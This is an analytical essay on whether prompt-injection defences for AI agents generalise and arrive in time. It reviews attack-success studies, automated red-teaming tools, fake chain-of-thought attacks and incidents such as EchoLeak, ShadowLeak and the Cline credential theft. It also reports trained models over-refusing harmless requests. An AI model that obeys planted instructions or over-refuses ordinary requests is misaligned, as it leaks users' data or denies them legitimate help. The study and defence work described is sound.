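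Anyone can download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, so their results are a useful guide to what outsiders might achieve. Each broke Argon in about 3% of scenarios within 150 queries. An outsider would have to build an attacking system as good as Google's and make those queries without getting caught. But open models are improving too, and 3% is well above the 0% in most of Argon's row of the table.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a real user, partly because the target actions were harmless. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions because they wanted to measure only whether a model followed an injection, and a model might follow one but refuse at the last moment if it recognised that the action was dangerous. They also argue that an attacker could build a harmful act out of steps that each look innocent. Even so, a model that records a stranger's blood pressure readings might well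 refuse to send the stranger money.

The other reason is that Google's defences outside the model were switched off in the main tests. In a smaller test with the defences on, an attacker running on GLM-5.3 broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in six of 80 scenarios, compared with roughly nine in ten in the main tests. The smaller test allowed only 25 queries and used openly malicious goals, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the defences. But it does show that the headline figures are a poor forecast of what would happen to a Gemini user.

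### Rare successes of many kinds

A low attack success rate could mean that a model has one weakness left or many that are each hard to exploit, and the two cases need different repairs. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tried to distinguish them in *AutoPI* by sorting successful injections by technique.

Damianakis and Psounis's attacker succeeded against Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent small model from Anthropic, in only six of 97 scenarios, even with up to 529 attempts at each. Yet those successes included techniques from five of the six broad classes in the scheme they used, which suggests that a single fix would not stop them all. However, six injections are very few to generalise from, one injection can combine several techniques, and they had built the attacker to look for variety.

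They also report another team's tests of three published defences. Each defence lowered the number of distinct vulnerabilities by 7% to 19%, but none lowered the number of injection methods that worked.

Damianakis and Psounis work from a conjecture that successful injections form clusters, roughly one per technique, with gaps in between. If that's right, the number of clusters matters much more than the number of individual attack texts, and a developer might be able to block the clusters one at a time. The conjecture is unproven and has so far served mainly as a guide to designing attacks.

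### The same argument about ordinary software

Security researchers argued over a very similar question in the mid-2000s. Companies were spending heavily on finding and patching flaws in their software, and Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, asked whether this left any fewer flaws for criminals to find. In the simplest model he used, the rate at which people discover flaws is

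$$r(t) = N b\, e^{-bt}$$

where $N$ is the number of flaws in a release of the software, $b$ is how quickly people find them and $t$ is the time since release. As people find and fix flaws, fewer remain and discoveries slow down. If discoveries don't slow down, the projected number of flaws is, in Rescorla's words, "effectively infinite".

Rescorla examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no clear decline in the rate at which people found flaws in any of them. He couldn't rule out that the rate would stay the same for years. In that case fixing a flaw does little good, because criminals would probably never have found that particular one, and they have plenty of others to choose from.

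Ozment and Schechter answered him in 2006 in *Milk or Wine*, using better records of when each flaw had entered the code. They studied OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, and tracked the flaws already present at the start of a seven-and-a-half-year period. People reported 58 of them in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, which Ozment and Schechter estimated was about two-thirds of the total. The supply was shrinking, but slowly, since it took more than two and a half years to find the first half of the reported flaws. They could not adjust for how hard people were looking, so some of the decline may have been loss of interest. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, added nine years of data on the Firefox browser, and found that both became less vulnerable.

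Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, from April 2026, states this view most confidently, arguing that software has a limited number of defects and that developers are becoming able to find every one. Mozilla had just fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had helped it find.

A steady rate of discovery would be stronger evidence of an unlimited supply in Rescorla's data than in the 2025 contest. Rescorla counted each flaw once and assumed that patches removed the flaws people found, whereas the contest counted every rewording of an attack and nobody removed the flaws.

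The good news from OpenBSD doesn't transfer easily to AI models either. At least 61% of its code was the same at the end of the study as at the beginning, so developers were working through a fixed stock of flaws. AI companies replace their models every few months, and each new model may have weaknesses the old one didn't. A software patch also usually changes only a few lines, whereas retraining can change any part of a model's behavior. For example, SecAlign's training made an email assistant more likely to act on false claims of permission.

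Mozilla is confident that Firefox's flaws are finite because people designed the browser in separate parts, so that others could reason about whether each part was correct. Nobody designed a language model's weights that way. Injections also exploit a behaviour that developers want to keep, since an agent that never acted on anything it read would be useless. Developers therefore can't hope to remove a model's weaknesses one by one, as Mozilla is doing with Firefox. They could still exhaust the supply of attacks if each round of training removed a whole family of them, including wordings that nobody had thought of yet.

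## Does a repair stop attacks it was not trained on?

Training on known attacks has often left models open to new ones. The best-known evidence is an October 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. One was the training method Meta-SecAlign. Its developers had reported that the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

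A model can learn to resist a set of attacks without learning whose orders to follow. Suppose a developer trains an email agent on a thousand injections, all of them demands in capital letters at the end of a message. The agent might learn to take orders only from the user, as the developer wants, or it might just learn to ignore text in capital letters at the end of a message. It would resist all thousand attacks either way, so running them again can't show which it learned. Testing it with an injection written as a polite request in the middle of a message might show the difference.

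Held-out tests are meant to detect that difference, and they are more informative when their attacks differ more from those used in training. *TRACER* (2026) trained models against indirect injection, then tested them on new tasks and new wordings but the same families of attack. It therefore claims robustness only to "known or family-matched attacks". Its test rules out memorising exact texts, but an agent that had merely learned to distrust capital letters could also pass such a test.

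In an adaptive test, the tester doesn't have to guess what the model has learned. If demands written in lower case work, for example, a persistent attacker will soon find out. But a model can also pass such a test because the attacker was weak.

### How the twelve defences failed

Some of the twelve defences add warnings or markers to the prompt, some train the model, some screen text with a separate detector, and the rest use a secret signal that an injection would disturb. Nasr and colleagues adapted existing attack methods to each defence rather than inventing a new kind of attack. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants.

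The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, a detector. Attacks on MELON, which runs the agent twice and compares its actions, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. In a subset of scenarios, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human contestant succeeded in each scenario.

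The attackers could use a lot of computing power, because the aim was to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. The results are therefore of little help in estimating how much an attack would cost a criminal, and that cost matters to a company that hopes only to make attacks unprofitable.

Nasr and colleagues base their explanation of the defences that rely on training on research in image recognition. Models trained on stored sets of subtly altered pictures soon failed on new altered pictures. It helped to create the pictures during training, against the current version of the model. But this protected models only against the kinds of alteration used in training.

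Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for shortcuts learned by models trained to resist prompt injection. They put two harmless exam questions in each prompt. On general-knowledge questions, a Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Before that training, the model refused only 4% of the second questions. Injections in the training data tend to come late in the prompt, so the model seems to have learned to refuse requests that appear there. Adding a single word common in attacks also raised refusals of harmless requests by up to 50%.

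These experiments measured false alarms. They didn't test whether attacks that avoid the usual position and vocabulary get through, but they explain how a defence can score almost perfectly on stored attacks and then fail when an attacker changes the form of the attack.

### A partial gain for Gemini 2.5

Google had already tried training Gemini 2.5 on stronger attacks, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They wrote varied conversations in which an agent used tools, and used automated attackers to produce thousands of injections that succeeded in those conversations. For each injection, they generated a response that ignored it and did what the user had asked, then trained the model on those responses.

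Training excluded some tools, including the calendar. In the test, the attacker tried to make the model leak a passport number. The table shows the share of test conversations in which each method's best attack succeeded. TAP and actor-critic produce attacks in ordinary language, while beam search produces strings of random-looking tokens.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 (%) | Email, Gemini 2.5 (%) | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 (%) | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 (%) |
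|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

On average, the attacks' success rate fell by 47 percentage points. After the repair, attacks that used random-looking strings almost never worked, even with the calendar tool, which the model hadn't trained on, so some of what it learned carried over. Against TAP, the best ordinary-language attack, the repair helped a good deal with email but hardly at all with the calendar. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best calendar attack on Gemini 2.5, half as many as on Gemini 2.0.

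The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater capability partly explains why ordinary-language attacks fell less, since a model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's instructions.

They also replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, using tools that Gemini 2.5 hadn't trained on. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%. This was a good held-out test by the usual standards, but nobody had adapted the attacks to Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there.

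A much simpler measure worked better in the calendar test. When the developers added a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But the warning would hinder users who want the agent to share their details with someone, so Google can't switch it on everywhere.

### GPT-5.6, test by test

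OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, which is a much stronger attacker than Google's was in 2025. GPT-5.6's results range from almost perfect to mediocre, depending on the test.

The best result is for direct injections, where OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks. The model had already trained on direct injections from GPT-Red. Direct injections are also probably easier to resist, because the rule under attack is explicit and the model doesn't need to extract anything useful from the attacker's message.

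Training can make models much more resistant to a class of direct attack once the developer knows about the technique. For example, an early version of GPT-Red found that models could mistake text imitating their private reasoning for their own reasoning. On OpenAI's test of this technique, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

To test indirect injection, Wallace and colleagues reran their rebuilt version of the 2025 contest against GPT-5.6, and under 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that when OpenAI tested indirect injection in August, attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These rates measure the share of test attempts that succeeded, not a real user's risk of suffering an attack.

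GPT-5.6 also resisted every stored attack that people had written for the contest. (The grader recorded one success by mistake.) This result is better than the one against GPT-Red, but the test is weaker because people wrote those attacks in 2025 against older models. OpenAI's models now score too similarly on stored attacks for these tests to distinguish them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the model's safety documentation, reports that Sol resisted all known attacks on connected apps in one test. The earlier GPT-5.5 Instant had also scored 100%, and GPT-5.3 Instant 99.8%.

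The worst results come from tests that OpenAI designed to be unfamiliar to the model. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on a defending model, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one set of tasks from each area of work, and all agentic coding tasks, out of training and used them for testing. Across these tests GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks.

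All four results can be true because they have different denominators. Suppose GPT-Red makes 1,000 attempts, of which 50 are strong, and only 20 succeed, all of them strong. The attack success rate is 2%, yet the model resists only 60% of the strong attacks. The average in the repeated contest includes all of GPT-Red's failures. The set of stronger attacks excludes most such failures because it contains only attacks that worked well on another model. Grading mistakes and ambiguous cases also lower some scores, so no model could reach 100% on every test.

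The held-out tests are the most relevant to whether repairs generalise, and the results are fairly encouraging. GPT-5.6 became more resistant to the stronger attacks during training although it never trained on them, so it did more than memorise the attacks it trained on. But GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and the held-out ones, so the test can't show whether GPT-5.6 would resist a technique that GPT-Red never produces.

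OpenAI made the attacker and most of the tests, and it ran the tests itself. The contest scenarios came from outside, as did one test of direct injection based on an online game called Tensor Trust. Anthropic published a coding result that is worse for OpenAI than the contest figure. Attacks on OpenAI's coding agent, running without its automatic reviewer, succeeded 19% of the time. Anthropic is a competitor and the attacks were different, but one would expect a weaker result in coding because OpenAI had held that area out of training. However, OpenAI ran the repeated contest without the safeguards that surround its products, so the same attacks should succeed less often against real users.

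OpenAI also reports that the training didn't affect the model's ordinary abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no scores to support this. If this is true, GPT-5.6 has avoided the main fault of the StruQ model that refused harmless exam questions.

### PIPETTE: more attacks and a weaker defence

GPT-Red can produce any number of attacks, which raises the question of whether training on more of them improves a repair. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, by training models on the attacks each one found.

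Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three kinds of attack that neither had seen. Under whichever of the three attacks worked best against it, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked on 19 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the other copy (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

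The researchers repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a second training method, in which the model copies recorded good behaviour instead of earning rewards for its own. The table gives the worst-case success rates, with a third column for the researchers' own tool, PIPETTE.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks (%) | Trained on PISmith's attacks (%) | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks (%) |
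|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 27.5 | 47.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 15.0 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 25.0 | 27.5 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying | 15.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 |

PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but outside the first row the gap between PISmith and RL-Hammer is only one or two tasks out of 40. The two tools also found almost the same number of attacks on the Llama model (1,783 and 1,671), so those rows provide little evidence about the effect of quantity. The claim that a larger collection can give a worse defence therefore depends mostly on the eight-task difference in the first row, which could be partly luck.

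He and colleagues attribute the result to how attack tools learn. A tool is rewarded for every success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it can keep earning rewards by repeating it. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had noticed that the tool satisfied these measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. On this account, PISmith's 7,132 attacks were largely rewordings of a few techniques, and a model trained on them learned to resist those few.

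To check, the researchers had a language model describe the technique behind each attack, and condensed the descriptions into a short list of basic techniques. A model then scored how well the list explained a separate set of attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 early in the run, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two of nine stages. Nobody has compared the model's scores with human judgements. The researchers also don't claim that narrow coverage is the only reason for the weaker defence.

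Their remedy gives the attack tool an extra reward when an attack works and uses a technique not yet explained by the list. The list grows during the run and keeps its earlier entries, so the tool can't earn the reward again by reusing an old technique. PIPETTE's score on Qwen3-4B reached about 0.60. Its collection produced the strongest defence in all four comparisons and was also the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B. Having many attacks evidently does no harm if they are varied. But because PIPETTE's collections were also the most varied, the experiment can't completely separate the effects of size and variety.

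The second half of the method trains the agent to check the latest text for attempts to redirect it, and to check that each planned action serves the user's request before acting. With both halves in place, fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on the two small models. Attackers with about 250 tries per task succeeded more often. The stronger of two such attacks succeeded on 92.5% of the 40 tasks on GPT-OSS-20B before training and 10% after it. On Qwen3.6-27B, the rate fell from 70% to 5%.

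The trained models remained mostly as good at ordinary tasks as the originals. With no attack, the trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of tasks, compared with 62% for the original. Under attack, the trained Qwen3.6-27B completed 90% of the users' tasks, compared with 97.5% for the original.

The 40 tasks were a stress test, because the researchers chose ones in which fixed attacks had already hijacked the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The rates shouldn't be read as averages for all tasks. The model that wrote the adaptive attacks was very small, which made the test easier, and DeepMind's tests of Gemini 4 Argon suggest that a stronger attacker could change the results a great deal. The researchers ran only one round of attack and repair, so they didn't look for new weaknesses that the training might have created.

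### Variety and quantity in other studies

Other work supports the first part of this account, that attack tools tend to repeat themselves. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured the average difference between attacks a model wrote for the same goal. That difference fell by more than a third in each of three training runs, while between 17% and 34% of the training attacks succeeded. The three runs used the same set of goals, so they are weaker confirmation than three separate experiments. OpenAI had seen the same repetition in its early trials of GPT-Red.

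Rewarding variety is a less reliable cure. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), an attacker rewarded for variety did slightly worse on familiar goals and better on unfamiliar ones. But with some settings the reward made training collapse, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Neither of these papers trained a defender on the attacks, so they can't show that variety makes a better defence. The closest evidence comes from an earlier paper by the PIPETTE team, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B on a mixture of fixed attacks and attacks found by RL-Hammer. The average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the repair did generalise to some extent. For one unseen family, though, the rate rose from 25.7% before training to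 30.7% after. RL-Hammer's attacks had concentrated on two techniques that this family doesn't use.

The same paper compared runs with and without a reward for varied attacks, training a new defender on the attacks from each stage. With the reward, the success rate of unseen attacks fell from 50% at the first stage to 20% at the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The trends suggest that variety helps, but the two runs finished only five percentage points apart, and the run with the reward started with a much higher rate.

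Training attacks can also go out of date as the model changes. PISmith and RL-Hammer attacked a model that stayed the same throughout, so their collections couldn't include attacks on weaknesses that appeared only after training. *SecPO* (2026) follows the lesson from image recognition more closely and improves its injections against the model as training proceeds, using 240 trials to find the best one. The paper also describes attacks that still succeeded against the finished model, to guide later defences. Self-play keeps GPT-Red's attacks up to date in a similar way.

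These studies give good reason to doubt that the number of attacks used in training is a good predictor of how well a model will resist new ones. The evidence that varying the techniques helps is suggestive but not firm, since the direct comparisons come from one group working with small models and few tasks. It is consistent with the results for Gemini 2.5, which was trained on thousands of successful attacks but remained vulnerable to one method in a tool it hadn't trained on.

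Training on varied attacks also has a limit, because a tool can only supply techniques it can find. A developer could get round this by changing what the model learns from each attack. In their earlier paper, He and colleagues kept the training attacks the same but taught the model to reason about whether its next action followed from the user's request. This reasoning cut the success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%, and that of an adaptive attack from 40% to 27.5%. These results are some of the best evidence that a model can learn something closer to the intended rule from a limited set of examples. In PIPETTE, the same kind of reasoning made less difference. Training by rewards alone had already cut the success rate of one unseen attack from 46.2% to 3.6%, and adding the reasoning lowered it only to 2.4%.

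Such reasoning is harder when a user asks the agent to deal with the whole inbox, because acting on a stranger's request may then be part of the job.

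## Do repairs arrive before attackers strike?

A repair that generalises well can still come too late. In December 2025 OpenAI claimed to be finding new attack strategies "internally before they show up in the wild". Finding them first prevents harm only if outsiders would have found the same weakness anyway, the repair reaches users before anyone exploits that weakness, and attackers don't soon find a way round the repair.

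Let $q$ be the probability that outsiders would have found the weakness, $s$ the probability that the repair then ships first, and $h$ the probability that it then holds. Early repair prevents the harm with probability

$$P = q\,s\,h$$

If each probability is 70%, early repair prevents the harm only about a third of the time. A late repair is still worth making because it ends the attack sooner.

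If GPT-Red finds an attack that no outsider would have thought of for years, the testing is impressive, but repairing the weakness protects hardly anyone in the meantime unless the repair also stops attacks that outsiders do find. Rescorla made much the same objection to patching ordinary software.

### A weakness that several groups found

The best evidence on rediscovery comes from "fake chain of thought", text that imitates the model's own reasoning. An early version of GPT-Red found it, and OpenAI announced it as a novel class of attack. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues call it "independently novel" at the time of discovery and acknowledge that another group found it around the same time.

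*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) was written by just three researchers, two of whom list no institution. The team had no access to the weights of OpenAI's closed models and didn't revise an attack after it failed. In one test, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page. Ordinary injections made it leak the file 26% of the time on one model and at most 2% of the time on the others. Injections that imitated the model's reasoning worked 56% to 70% of the time.

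Participants in the 2025 contest were also using the technique, months before that paper appeared in March 2026. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attacks into 27 strategies, and this one had the highest success rate, 4.3% over about 13,900 attempts. The next two strategies succeeded almost as often, at 4.1% and 4.0%, and a typical attempt combined about four strategies. Most of the models also had their reasoning switched off. When the organisers reran successful attacks on other models, three other strategies did slightly better than this one.

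OpenAI hasn't said when its attacker found the technique, so outsiders can't tell who found it first. The date of the repair is also unclear. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the success rate of these attacks had fallen from above 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that improvement may have reached users earlier, because OpenAI had trained the models in between on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. Still, the technique was in use by the end of 2025 and published by March 2026, several months before OpenAI reported that it had largely dealt with it.

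The July figures are for direct injections, whereas the contest and the test with the file of secrets used indirect ones. The July figures are good evidence that OpenAI can sharply reduce a weakness it knows about, but weaker evidence that the repair protects an agent reading a stranger's web page.

### Whether that repair will hold

Ye and colleagues expect repairs of this kind to fail eventually. They trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activations, who the model thinks wrote a passage. In a case study on one of OpenAI's open models, passages written like reasoning scored 85% as the model's own reasoning, whether they carried the correct label or one saying that the user had written them. The model seemed to rely on the style of the text and ignore the label.

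This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% for the injections that confused the model least to 70% for those that confused it most. When the researchers reworded their fake reasoning to make the same argument without sounding like the model, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that developers are teaching models to recognise known attacks without removing the underlying confusion, which leaves them playing "whack-a-mole". They may be right about the models they examined, but the question is open for GPT-5.6, because even such a large fall could come from learning to recognise known attacks or from reducing the confusion itself. Their classifiers could help settle the question, but using them requires access to the model's internals, so OpenAI would have to run the test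 or let someone else do it.

### Attacks that only OpenAI has found

OpenAI also reported in its December post that its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. This is compatible with the history of fake chain of thought, since an automated attacker can find new attacks as well as ones that others also find.

But outsiders may already know a strategy that doesn't appear in their reports, because criminals don't publish what they find and researchers often wait for a repair before they publish. OpenAI didn't say how many of these unreported strategies there were or describe any of them separately, and fake chain of thought may itself have looked like one for a while. GPT-Red's lead over human red-teamers on the rebuilt contest is better evidence that it finds attacks people miss. However, GPT-5.5 also beat the human red-teamers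 when it could practise, so outsiders with a good public model may catch up quickly.

OpenAI could estimate $q$ from its records by counting how many of its attacker's techniques later turned up elsewhere. The delay before each one turned up would be the time OpenAI had for the repair.

### How long repairs have taken

Outside researchers have reported several weaknesses in products already in use, and these cases have clearer dates. One of the best known is EchoLeak, in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Hive Security describes an attack that begins with an email the user never opens. Copilot reads the email while summarising the mailbox, then sends the user's files to the attacker. Hive Security dates the discovery to June 2025, but that is when it became public. The security firm Aim Security had told Microsoft about it in January, and Microsoft had repaired it before Aim published.

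The security firm Radware found an attack, ShadowLeak, that made ChatGPT's research agent leak data from a connected inbox. Radware reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. By late September Radware had reported a second attack, ZombieAgent, that bypassed the fix, and OpenAI blocked that one in December.

Perplexity was much quicker to repair Comet, its AI browser, but no more successful. Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported in July 2025 that a web page could hijack Comet's assistant. Perplexity shipped a repair within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. A second repair seemed to work in mid-August, but Brave tested it again after publishing its findings and found it incomplete too.

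Google declined to repair one reported weakness. In September 2025 the security firm FireTail reported that Gemini would read instructions written in characters that people can't see. Google classed this as social engineering, which means tricking a person, even though no person would see the text, and took no action. A company with a fast repair process can therefore still leave a weakness open because it doesn't consider it a flaw.

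The worst outcome involved Cline, a popular coding agent. Its developers used another AI agent to sort incoming bug reports, and the researcher Adnan Khan found that a malicious report could hijack that agent and expose the credentials for publishing Cline. He told the developers on 1 January 2026 and got no answer for five weeks. When he published his findings on 9 February, they removed the sorting agent within an hour but didn't replace all the credentials properly. Eight days later, someone used a stolen credential to release a tampered version of Cline that installed another AI agent on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times. Khan believes the attacker found his test of the weakness and copied it.

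| Product | Reported | Repaired | Way round the repair | Known criminal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot (EchoLeak) | January 2025 | By June 2025 | None reported | None reported |
| ChatGPT research agent (ShadowLeak) | June 2025 | August 2025 | ZombieAgent, closed in December 2025 | None reported |
| Perplexity Comet | July 2025 | July 2025, again in August | Both repairs incomplete | None reported |
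| Google Gemini (invisible characters) | September 2025 | Declined | – | None reported |
| Cline's bug-sorting agent | January 2026 | February 2026 | Stolen credential still worked | Yes, February 2026 |

Five well-known cases are not enough to establish a typical repair time, and researchers are more likely to write about a company that was slow or careless. In these cases, repairs took from two days to about five months, and the quickest one didn't hold. Two of the four repaired products needed another repair for a closely related attack, so $h$ may be well below one.

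The delay in Cline's case came from the developers' five weeks of silence, not from the difficulty of stopping injections. Once they paid attention, they needed less than an hour, because they switched the agent off instead of trying to retrain it. David C would favour that kind of repair, but it came too late because the attacker already had what the agent could reach. The silence would have mattered much less if the sorting agent had never had access to the publishing credentials.

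### Atlas and the July reports

OpenAI had been strengthening Atlas against injection long before its launch in October 2025, but outsiders found working attacks within days. Fortune (2025) reported that several people had shared successful injections on social media, including one that tampered with the user's clipboard. These attacks were demonstrations rather than thefts. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, pointed to systems for detecting and blocking attack campaigns quickly.

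Two months later OpenAI announced that it had retrained the agent, but an attack from its own automated attacker had prompted that update. OpenAI didn't say whether the update also stopped the attacks that people had posted in October, so we can't treat the two months as the time it took to fix them.

Some weaknesses in agents also fall outside this record. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four pieces of research published within about ten days and argued that they all revealed the same flaw. In one, the firm Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, such as reading the user's Gmail. If the user had let Claude act without asking, the task ran silently.

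That is a serious bug, but it isn't a prompt injection. The extension fails to check whether a click is real, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. A programmer can add that check and test it, so a quick repair here would be little evidence of how fast Anthropic can stop injections. The case does support limiting what an agent may do without asking, since that limit helps however an attacker gets in.

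### What attackers are putting on the web

The Cline attack is unusual. Most of what researchers have found outside the laboratory is crude, and they can seldom show that it worked.

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections on the public web. It searched monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages for phrases common in injections, had Gemini judge the matches, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. The real injections included pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents off a site. A small number were meant to steal data, and others were meant to delete the files of anyone whose agent read the page. Google thought the file-deletion example it showed was unlikely to succeed.

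Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious injections rose by 32%. Google gave no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. Google also found little use of the data-stealing attacks that researchers had published in 2025, which is more useful for judging the speed of repair. On the public web at least, criminals had been slow to adopt published attacks, and developers had months to respond. These findings don't cover attacks sent by email, such as EchoLeak.

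In a second search, reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, roughly one page in 100,000. Most used one of a few recurring templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Many were attempts by site owners to protect their content or detect bots, rather than attacks on users.

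Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often models obey injections in web pages, which most field studies don't do. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, when smaller models read pages as plain text. Models complied less often when the page's structure was kept. These controlled trials don't measure the number of victims, but they suggest that most injections now on the web would fail against a good model.

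*Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, gives a more alarming account. A page selling "military glasses" contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it, the first attack of this kind the researchers had seen. Other pages tried to make agents delete databases or buy subscriptions. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are using injection as a weapon, which seems fair as a description of what they are trying to do. But its researchers knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad-checking system. They rated severity by what each attacker wanted, so an injection rated "critical" may never have worked on any agent.

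The techniques they found were mostly claims of authority and other tricks that people use on each other. A developer with GPT-Red may be well ahead of attackers like these, but that lead might not last, because criminals can now buy the attacks. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reported in July that sellers on closed criminal forums were developing and advertising injection tools. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the tools hide commands in emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations, and cost $150 a month.

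A subscription spreads the cost of finding an injection across many customers. An attacker who spent 20,000 dollars finding one had to earn that back alone, but a seller at this price recovers it from 134 customers in the first month. Each customer can then attack people who would not have been worth a 20,000-dollar search. However, Proofpoint's evidence shows only that the tools are on sale, and some of what criminals sell each other doesn't work. Proofpoint and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against these attacks.

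### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest theft so far to involve a company's own AI tool. Betz (2026), in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist*, reports that the hackers began with a sham interview and went on to take over an employee's computer and an internal AI tool. The attack was probably not an example of prompt injection.

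Someone who already controls an employee's computer can give the employee's AI tool orders directly, without hiding instructions in a document and hoping that the tool obeys. The Binance theft would count as an injection only if Binance showed that the tool had followed planted text against the wishes of the person using it. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company responded by rebuilding systems and withdrawing the affected engineers' credentials, which is what a company would do after any stolen login.

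The theft does bear on how much an agent should be able to access. Ori Segal, the security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, thought the only new element was that the victim had an AI tool for the hackers to use. Tighter limits on what that tool could do might have helped, but training it to ignore injections would not have, because the hackers' commands appeared to come from its rightful user.

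### What secrecy about repairs hides

Companies have good reason to keep quiet about a weakness until they have repaired it. If Khan is right, Cline's attacker learned from a researcher's test. A company that published every attack its automated attacker found would also be giving criminals attacks to use.

That doesn't explain why so few companies publish dates afterwards. OpenAI said in December that it had "recently" updated Atlas, but not when its attacker found the resignation-email attack or how long users had been exposed to it. It published success rates for the fake chain-of-thought attack on two models, but not when the attack was discovered. OpenAI also took about three months to disclose GPT-Red's self-copying injections.

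Without those dates, outsiders can't estimate $s$. The closest evidence OpenAI offers is that GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many failures on its hardest direct-injection test as the company's best model from four months earlier. That is rapid progress for a model, but slow compared with the Cline attack, where the tampered version appeared eight days after publication. Any protection within the first week therefore has to come from filters, monitoring and limits on the agent.

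Secrecy can also hide successful repairs. If OpenAI repairs a weakness and criminals later try it and fail, the public sees nothing, while a repair that comes too late may make the news. No criminal use was reported in four of the five cases above, which could mean that the repairs came in time, that nobody was trying, or that someone succeeded without being noticed. Companies that run these agents could help distinguish these explanations by searching their older logs for attempts to use a weakness after they repair it, and publishing the date of the first attempt.

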